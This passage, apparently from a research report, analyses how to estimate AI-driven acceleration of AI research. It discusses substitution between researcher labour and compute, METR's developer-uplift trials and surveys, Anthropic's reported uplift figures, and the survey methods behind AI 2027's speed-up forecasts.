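Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier-sized experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because at that value a growing research workforce could have made up for part of the loss.

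He also thinks some routes to better AI, such as better data or better tools built around existing models, may need few large experiments. Companies would shift their effort to whichever route makes the best use of plentiful labour. The constant-elasticity function describes a single process, so it can't represent this choice.

### Reasoning backwards from a maximum speed

Another way to choose ρ is to guess the maximum speed-up from adding researchers without adding compute. Davidson imagines giving today's AI companies trillions of superintelligent researchers but no new chips. The researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software. He finds a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible, and less than 30 times somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

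Davidson's ρ of −0.2 expresses a judgment about how much research could speed up, and the conversion from speed to ρ depends on the weights given to compute and the other inputs. A maximum speed-up of 30 times corresponds to a ρ of −0.2 with equal weights, but −0.12 if compute has a weight of two thirds. A modeller who combines Davidson's −0.2 with the higher weight gets a maximum of 7.6 times, which Davidson would reject.

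The choice of ρ within Davidson's range starts to matter somewhat before labour has grown about 100,000-fold, the point until which he says it matters little. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1,000 times as much labour speeds up research 32-fold for ρ = 0 and only tenfold for ρ = −0.2. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

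### Slow employees and an abacus

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the function itself. He imagines a company with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is of average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than normal. With ρ = −0.4, the function implies that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would make Bob's research only a few times faster, yet real companies are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. Because the function treats both inputs alike, it also implies that modern chips would hardly help a company with today's staff and an abacus.

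Davidson replies that equal weights on labour and compute are not justified in Bob's case. They are reasonable today because companies pay a lot for talented researchers and also want more chips, so more of either would help. Bob has far more chips than he can use, so extra labour would be worth much more to him than extra compute. The arithmetic supports Davidson. If a real company has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth as much labour as the company. With equal weights for the company and a ρ of −0.4, Bob's research runs about 1,900 times more slowly than the company's.

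Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs matter equally today, then 1% more labour would have sped up research by only about 0.02% at the start of that period. That is hard to believe, because AI had far fewer researchers then. With ρ = −0.155, the figure is a more believable 0.19%. If labour substitutes poorly for compute, companies should also spend a falling share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they have not. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple version of the function, and so moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

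That objection does not defeat the version based on frontier-sized experiments, because the number of such experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, and their rising cost explains why companies spend more on compute. Greenblatt argues against this version by imagining a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one. He guesses that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level of today's staff, so by the same reasoning, a company whose employees were ten times faster and all as good as OpenAI's best should progress at least ten times faster.

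If large experiments and labour are poor substitutes, the slow company should have no use for extra chips, since its employees couldn't write the code for the experiments its existing chips could run. Davidson doubts this, because the company could use spare chips to search automatically through possible model designs. He considers this the strongest argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one.

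However, the function does not quite imply the coincidence. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour slows research by a factor of 4.1, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by a factor of 2.4, so the returns shrink gradually. Greenblatt intuitively thinks 2.4 is too low, but a thought experiment can't settle whether it is. He also suggests that compute might limit what extra labour can achieve without labour ever limiting what extra compute can achieve. No value of ρ could describe this, because the function is symmetric.

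### What an experiment inside a company would have to vary

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Random assignment would prevent reverse causation, but the amounts have to vary widely to distinguish between values of ρ. With equal weights, ten times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of 2.4 for ρ = −0.4, 2.9 for ρ = −0.155 and 3.2 for ρ = 0. With 100 times as much labour, the factors are 3.9, 6.7 and 10, which a trial could plausibly tell apart.

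Some teams would need more labour and more compute at once, because otherwise the company could mistake losses from working in parallel for a shortage of compute. Suppose a team with ten times the labour progresses 2.4 times as fast. This could be because ρ is −0.4, or because ρ is 0 and a λ of 0.78 applies to all research inputs. Giving a team ten times as much of both inputs would separate the two explanations, since the team would progress ten times as fast in the first case and only six times as fast in the second.

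The trial would also have to vary the size of the experiments relative to the model they are meant to improve. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If methods from runs a thousandth of the size usually work in the full model, Whitfill and Wu's first version is more accurate, and if they usually fail, the second is. This test requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. The teams would also need time to reorganise around their new resources, or the trial would measure only short-run substitution.

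Running such a trial with human researchers would be very expensive, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour, which would also make a hundredfold increase feasible. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could help to estimate the compute weight a but would be almost no help in estimating ρ, because doubling labour has nearly the same effect at ρ = −0.4 as at ρ = 0.

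## Measuring today's speed-up in trials and at work

Researchers have measured uplift with randomized trials, surveys of technical workers, counts of code and transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents. Their results range from a slowdown to a 13-fold speed-up. Much of this spread exists because the studies measure different quantities under the same name, though AI tools also improved a great deal over the period.

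### From a faster task to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half her time on coding, and AI makes coding five times faster. What used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 20 hours for everything else and 4 hours for the code. The task has an uplift of 5, but her labour as a whole has an uplift of only 40/24, or 1.67. If coding takes up a share w of her time and goes g times faster, the general formula is

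labour uplift = 1/(1 − w + w/g)

The formula assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work, which is unlikely once code takes so much less time to write. METR (2026) gives an equivalent example in a note on task substitution. An engineer needs one hour to write a document and five hours to write a code change, until AI cuts the code change to one hour. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so it is best to spend half the time on each. With AI, the engineer can finish the old workload 1.67 times as fast. The value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.24 (the square root of 5), because the engineer produces much more code. The new workload would take three times as long without AI.

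METR calls these quantities uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind them. They always run from smallest to largest in that order if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. Uplift on old tasks leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that AI has made quicker. Uplift on new tasks counts all the time that work would have taken before AI, even if nobody would have spent that long on it. In METR's example, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The measured speed-up is 3.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website adds little to the research.

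Research progress speeds up even less, because experiments have to wait for compute. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) uses Greenblatt's estimate that progress rises with labour uplift to the power of 0.55. METR's highest exponent is 0.35. The table applies both exponents to the case where coding is half the work and goes five times faster.

| Way of counting | Labour uplift | Progress uplift, exponent 0.55 | Progress uplift, exponent 0.35 |
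|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Value | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.33 |
| New tasks | 3.00 | 1.83 | 1.47 |

A tool that makes coding five times faster may therefore speed up research progress by as little as 20%. Forecasting models need the value row, but trials and surveys mostly measure something closer to the other two rows.

### A trial with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report METR's first randomized trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed,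 developers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their screens as they worked.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. Earlier field studies, which found 14% to 51% more output, were open to this problem because they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests (code changes that a developer submits for review).

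In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which is a task uplift of 0.84. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read a detailed description of the study were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

After finishing the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. That implies an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. This error is more worrying for modellers than the error in the experts' forecasts, because the developers had just done the work themselves. Surveys of AI company staff ask for the same kind of judgment.

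The slowdown itself is a poor guide to AI research in 2026. The tools are long out of date, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers knew them extremely well. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other nine.

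### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out many steps of a task on their own. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect. The results correspond to task uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, the range Kokotajlo weighed in his own estimate.

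METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

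The missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, though how much larger is hard to say. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately lean high. In a more extreme hypothetical case, if a quarter of the developers' work never entered the trial and AI did that quarter ten times faster, a measured uplift of 1.06 would correspond to a true uplift of 1.37.

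This problem will get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. Setting the tasks would stop developers from withholding some, but the result would depend on which tasks METR chose. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but developers who refuse to work without AI would then not take part at all.

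Analysing transcripts of work with AI avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR (2026) did an exploratory analysis of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times in January 2026. These figures cover only tasks that staff chose to give the agent, many of which they might not have done otherwise. METR therefore treats them as a soft upper limit on the true uplift and believes the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

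### Asking workers about value as well as speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR suspected that people who report a speed-up are thinking of their new tasks, so it also asked about the value of their work. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

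The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. This gap is in the direction the substitution argument implies, though METR had expected it to be bigger. On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

Some of the answers suggest that people found the questions difficult. METR designed two of the value questions so that their answers would agree, but the answers differed noticeably. It also expected higher numbers from the question about copies, because working in parallel causes losses, but the answers were not clearly higher. The losses may be small when a team replaces one person, but it seems more likely that respondents did not think about them.

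People who used AI more, had more experience with it, used Claude Code or Codex, or worked at startups reported larger gains in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overestimate, or overcorrected. They may also do different work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If its staff did correct their estimates, even by too much, then what people have read about uplift affects the uplift they report.

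The sample is far from representative. METR found many participants through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It looked closely at seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. If everyone in the survey exaggerated by the same factor as the developers in the first trial, a reported uplift of 2 would mean an actual uplift of about 1.3. Nobody knows whether that factor still applies, now that people have more experience with better tools.

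To check the reported gains, METR also asked respondents how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep access to AI tools for that month. The median answer was 29%. METR regards this as weak support for the reported gains, partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit. Even accurate answers would describe the labour of individuals, most of them outside the leading AI companies, and would still need to be converted into an effect on research progress.

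### More code than finished software

Records of work do not depend on anyone's opinion, but AI can change what a unit of output is worth. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests were 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. If those two figures are taken at face value, releases rose by about 19% with each doubling of coding activity. At that rate, the increase in pull requests that He and colleagues found would produce only about 1.2 times as many releases. However, the 180% is the top of a range, so releases may rise somewhat more with each doubling, and a release can also contain more than it used to.

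Besides writing code, releasing software requires deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing what doesn't work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

Epoch AI estimated output in hours of work instead of counting pull requests. It asked AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each contribution by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day without AI, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must account for some of it. Epoch AI treats the figures only as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers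 without AI would have built less or built something different.

A similar problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks five times faster. They calculated a productivity gain of about 17%, which is 0.11 times the natural logarithm of 5. METR objects that each task in the study is a group of smaller tasks. Translators may use Claude for the paragraphs it handles well and do the rest themselves, so the fivefold speed-up need not apply to all the work in the group.

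### What AI companies report about themselves

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Lifland and his colleagues asked four researchers with experience at frontier AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. They estimated that it was speeding up progress across their whole company by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2. Lifland suspected that even this was too high, because people tend to underestimate how much smaller the gain in research progress is than the gain in labour. At least two of the respondents seemed not to distinguish between these gains. Another researcher he spoke to later estimated a factor of 2.

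Anthropic has since published several figures that seem hard to reconcile. In spring 2026, its staff reported a fourfold uplift in their own output. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Yet in April, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview said AI's effect on the pace of progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling".

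Kwa argues that the code figure and the system card can both be right. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has not sped up the other half, and that the two kinds of work combine in Cobb-Douglas form. Eight times as much code then gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. With Greenblatt's exponent, research progress is 1.77 times as fast, which is still below a doubling.

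He also tested whether the result depends on how well coding can replace other research work. It barely does, as the labour uplift is 2.75 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 2.91 at an elasticity of 2. At 0.5, the two are poor substitutes, so researchers would move time away from coding. Coding would then take up only 17% of their working time and would have to go 23 times faster to yield eight times the code. At 2, the two are good substitutes, so researchers would spend 83% of their time coding and would need to code only 4.8 times faster.

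The estimate is sensitive, however, to the share of coding in the original work, which Kwa sets at 0.5 with considerable uncertainty. The labour uplift would be 1.9 if the share were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits their research, so the time they spend producing extra code is taken as evidence of its value. But they may produce it because coding with AI is fun or because the company encourages it.

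The estimate would also fall if developers using AI write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by that factor leaves 4.4. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code gives a labour uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, but he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

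The system card's statement constrains labour uplift very little. Research progress doubles only when labour uplift reaches 3.5 if the exponent is 0.55, or 7.2 if it is 0.35. The staff's figure of 4 would mean that progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1 with the higher exponent, which contradicts the statement, or 1.6 with the lower one, which could be consistent with it. Without a better estimate of how much compute limits research, nobody can tell whether the staff exaggerated.

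Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. It at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously.

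These shares alone don't determine the speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and AI had no effect on the rest, people would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. But people still supervise the 26% and get AI help with the rest, so the true speed-up could be lower or higher. The index also covers Anthropic's current work, which may include tasks that people take on only because AI makes them easy.

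Outside evaluators have had more access since then. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Access to company records evidently does not settle the size of the speed-up.

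### Extrapolating the speed-up

AI Futures Project now gives uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue when it forecasts the Automated Coder. The group finds it easier to estimate such a system's coding uplift than its time horizon. METR had already suggested that rough estimates of uplift could narrow forecasts more than time horizons do.

The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1 means no gain at all. If U₀ is today's coding uplift, U₁ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and D is the doubling time of the gain, the remaining time is

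D · log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how this time changes with the starting value and the doubling time.

| Coding uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
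|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Kokotajlo considered or chose all the starting values in the table. Halving the starting gain adds one doubling time to the forecast, so if today's uplift is 1.5 instead of 2, the Automated Coder arrives five months later. The final value matters less, since using the full AI Futures Model's value of 32 adds less than four months.

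Confusing the meanings of uplift can cause larger errors than ordinary mismeasurement. Anthropic's staff answered 4 when asked about their overall output, but the formula needs the uplift for coding alone. Suppose coding used to be half of their work and AI has helped with nothing else. If they meant the value of their work and Kwa's Cobb-Douglas model holds, coding must be 16 times faster. If they meant how long their current tasks would take without AI, and they still spend half their time coding, it must be seven times faster. With a doubling time of five months, the Automated Coder is less than two months away if uplift starts at 16, eight months away if it starts at 7, and 13 months away if it starts at 4. The forecast of less than two months is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that the staff's answer measures value.

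Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies on staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, grew from 0.25 to 3, a doubling every two months. AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, partly in deference to colleagues who think the gain grows more slowly. The uplift of 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, whereas the uplift of 4 is a geometric mean.

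AI Futures Project accepts that the employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration has increased over time. That is correct if they overstate the gain (uplift minus 1) by a constant factor. If they reported three times the true gain in both surveys, the true gain grew from 0.08 to 1, and the doubling time is the same. But overstating uplift itself by a constant factor does change the growth rate. If they overstated it by 20% in both surveys, true uplift grew from 1.04 to 3.3, and the doubling time falls from two months to 1.2. With the factor of 1.5 from METR's first trial, the earlier uplift would have been below 1, so there would be no initial gain and the formula would not work.

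Small errors in early measurements therefore matter a lot. If the first survey should have found 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time rises from 2 months to 2.7, and every forecast based on it becomes about 40% longer. AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when *AI 2027* came out. A lower past value makes growth since then look faster, even if the present estimate stays the same.

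METR's survey points to slower growth. Respondents' answers for March 2025 and March 2026 imply that the gain in value doubled about every seven months. Their forecast for March 2027 implies a doubling time of 20 months from now on, which would put an uplift of 20 more than seven years away. The respondents were describing the value of all their work, and people may be bad at imagining exponential growth. Still, the same people whose answers for the past year seem to support a fast trend do not expect it to continue.

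## Asking AI researchers for parameters instead of dates

A modeller can ask AI researchers for the numbers that a model needs instead of asking them when a milestone will arrive. For example, the modeller can ask how much slower their work would go with a tenth of the computing power. The modeller then uses the model to calculate the date.

The main argument for asking about parameters is that researchers know more about their own work than about the future. Most of them have waited for chips, hunted for bugs and worked with colleagues of very different ability, but none has seen research run without people. A question about dates also requires respondents to work out in their heads what the model would calculate. Progress can speed up or slow down depending on whether β is 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody has an intuition for that difference. Disagreements about parameters are also easier to examine.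 Two people who disagree about the value of extra chips can look for evidence, which is harder if one says 2030 and the other 2060.

The main argument against asking for parameters is that the most important ones describe situations as unfamiliar as the future. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, estimates how much a "superhuman coder" would speed up AI research. To make this estimate, a respondent must imagine AI agents that use 5% of a company's computing power, outnumber its researchers 30 to one and finish coding tasks 30 times faster than its best coder. The respondent must then compare this company with one that can run experiments on AI but can't use it as an assistant. The estimate makes sense only within the paper's model, and if that model is wrong, the forecast will be bad even if the estimate is good.

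### The effect of wording

Asking researchers directly for dates has produced inconsistent answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

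Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates forecast for tasks and occupations should be close together. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question first had respondents think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

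The forecasts also depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Those who named the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap exceeds the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since 2022, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

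Questions about parameters have the same weakness. The 2023 survey asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, including researcher effort. If progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, halving effort reduces progress by 29% for λ = 0.5 and 50% for λ = 1, and no value of λ gives a reduction of 100%. Across the inputs, Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

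Wording affects answers even when people describe their own recent work. METR (2026) found that technical workers reported a larger gain in speed than in value, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. That is a smaller gap than the one between 2047 and 2116, but a modeller who multiplies several such answers also multiplies their errors.

### Where the speed-up of 25 came from

*AI 2027* relies heavily on the speed-up from a "superhuman AI researcher". This system does the work of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company runs 30 copies of it for every human researcher it has. After trying three methods, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that software progress would be 25 times as fast with this system as with humans working without AI.

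For the first, they listed the ways such a system could help, guessed a speed-up for each and multiplied the guesses to get 417, which they set aside as too high. The same method had given 5.8 for the superhuman coder, and they adopted 5, although they noted that the implausible 417 was a reason to go lower.

The second method combined informal surveys with guesses:

- If researchers think 30 times faster, they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own thinking. Six AI safety researchers, polled on Slack, said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 0.6 times their current speed (the median answer). Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4, because research at leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth. Thirty times 0.22 is about 7.
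- For the 30-fold increase in copies, they guessed a further factor of 3.
- They asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median of eight answers was 6.25, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. Since real companies are somewhere in between, they used the square root, 2.5.
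- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, so they multiplied by a guess of between 0.25 and 0.95.

The result was 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. The third method started from Forethought's interviews with five researchers, who on average expected AI progress to become about five times as fast in a similar scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get the effect on software alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for better researchers, which gave 24.

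They were surprised that the last two methods agreed so well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Both results include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends, and much of the rest is guesswork. If they had kept the poll's 0.6 and assumed that every tenfold cut in compute has the same proportional effect, the first factor would have been 14 instead of 7, and the second method would have given about 52.

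The eight friends' answers matter even more for the next milestone, an AI that is vastly better than the best human researchers. Their median estimate was that research taste alone gives the best researcher a 3.25-fold advantage over the median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the new milestone as two of these gaps above the best human, so they squared 3.25, got about 10, and raised the speed-up from 25 to 250. A median estimate of 2 would have given a speed-up of 100, and 5 would have given 625.

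They also used the survey to estimate r. They assumed that AI reaches the level of a median researcher after ten years' worth of human research, and the level of the best after another five. Between those two levels, total research grows by half, or 0.58 doublings, while the value of the AI's work grows about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of 4. But their 80% range for the second period is 1 to 25 years, which gives values of r from 17 down to 1.3.

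Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch were more cautious. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Three also forecast the next step. Their median was 11.5 years for humans alone, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but one year with AI's help, compared with 0.3. Dividing the human-only median by the AI-assisted one gives an average speed-up of about 12 for the forecasters and 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The division is approximate and three people are a tiny sample, but the forecasters evidently expected much less help from AI.

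Other modellers who used surveys also chose lower numbers. Forethought combined surveys with other methods and assumed that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The AI Futures Project assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation when it replaced the *AI 2027* models.

### Questions about taste and scarce compute

The AI Futures Model extrapolates research taste beyond the human range by assuming that each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor. If the top researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, before the model's upper limit reduces the figure.

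AI Futures Project checked the assumption with a survey of 12 people, which compared top researchers with both the median and the 90th percentile. If the assumption is right and the top researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median, they should be about 2.2 times as good as someone at the 90th percentile. The answers fitted well, with the gain per standard deviation near the top being 1.01 times that over the whole upper half for a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 times for a population of 100. The group advises treating the result with great caution. Even a large survey could support the pattern only among humans, and the 50-fold figure concerns a level of ability that no respondent has encountered.

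The survey also doesn't settle how to combine individual taste into a company's taste. The model averages over the staff, so a few exceptional people add little, although in practice they often set the direction for everyone else. AI Futures Project agrees that a different way of combining taste might be better, but didn't have time to add one.

The questions about compute are closer to everyday experience, and a modeller can turn the answers into ρ. The six safety researchers on Slack also said how fast they would work with ten times as much compute, and their median answer was 1.18 times as fast. With labour fixed, the constant-elasticity function gives 1.18 for ten times the compute and 0.6 for a tenth of it only if the compute weight a is about 0.12 and ρ is about −0.57. If the median for a tenth of the compute had been 0.7 instead of 0.6, ρ would be −0.38, and if it had been 0.5, ρ would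 be −0.77. Individual answers to that question ranged from 0.2 to 1, so this poll cannot settle the dispute about ρ.

Asking about an extreme case would help more if anyone could answer reliably. One input to the AI Futures Model is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, and its 90% range is 2 to 201 times the normal rate. If research would run at 0.4 times the normal rate with a tenth of the compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, a limit of 201 on the speedup from coding labour implies a ρ of −0.20, and a limit of 20 implies −0.41.

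A limit of 2 is incompatible with 0.4. In the constant-elasticity function, a company with a tenth of the chips can go at most a tenth as fast as the limit for all the chips. If that limit is twice today's speed, the smaller company can reach at most 0.2 times today's speed, even with unlimited labour. Parameter questions have the advantage of allowing this kind of check, which is impossible with a single date. A respondent who sees the conflict can change one of the answers.

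### What the interviews add

The third method is based on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, conducted in March 2024 and described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewees imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company, all thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments grew as usual. They first reconsidered a project of their own that had lasted at least a month, then estimated the overall pace of AI progress, and finally discussed four gains: no bugs, better experiment design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. The last column of the table shows the product of these gains for the three interviewees who put a number on all four.

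| Researcher | Own project | Overall AI progress | Four specific gains multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | incomplete |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times | 400 to 20,000 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | incomplete |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

Researcher 3's detailed answers imply a speed-up at least 20 times greater than the same person's overall answer. Multiplying the detailed answers exaggerates the speed-up, because most of the gains apply only to the experimental part of a project and because the gains overlap. A better-designed experiment, for example, is often a smaller one. Kokotajlo and Lifland found that the specific gains typically multiplied to a higher figure than the direct answers, with an average of 14 compared with 5. Their own figure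 of 417 probably has the same problem. A modeller who splits a quantity into smaller questions also has to ask how the parts overlap, or the split may not improve the estimate.

Some of the direct answers are also hard to reconcile. Researcher 5 expected three years' worth of normal progress to take one year, and ten years' worth to take one or two years. If ten years' worth took only one year, the last seven years' worth would take no time.

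The estimates of the overall speed-up range from 1.5 to 20 times, so they barely constrain the strength of the compute bottleneck. If λ is 0.5, 30 copies of each researcher working at 30 times the speed increase effective labour 164-fold. With equal weights and fixed compute, a speed-up of 2 then implies a ρ of −1, while a speed-up of 20 implies a ρ of about 0.14 and no limit on the speed-up from adding labour.

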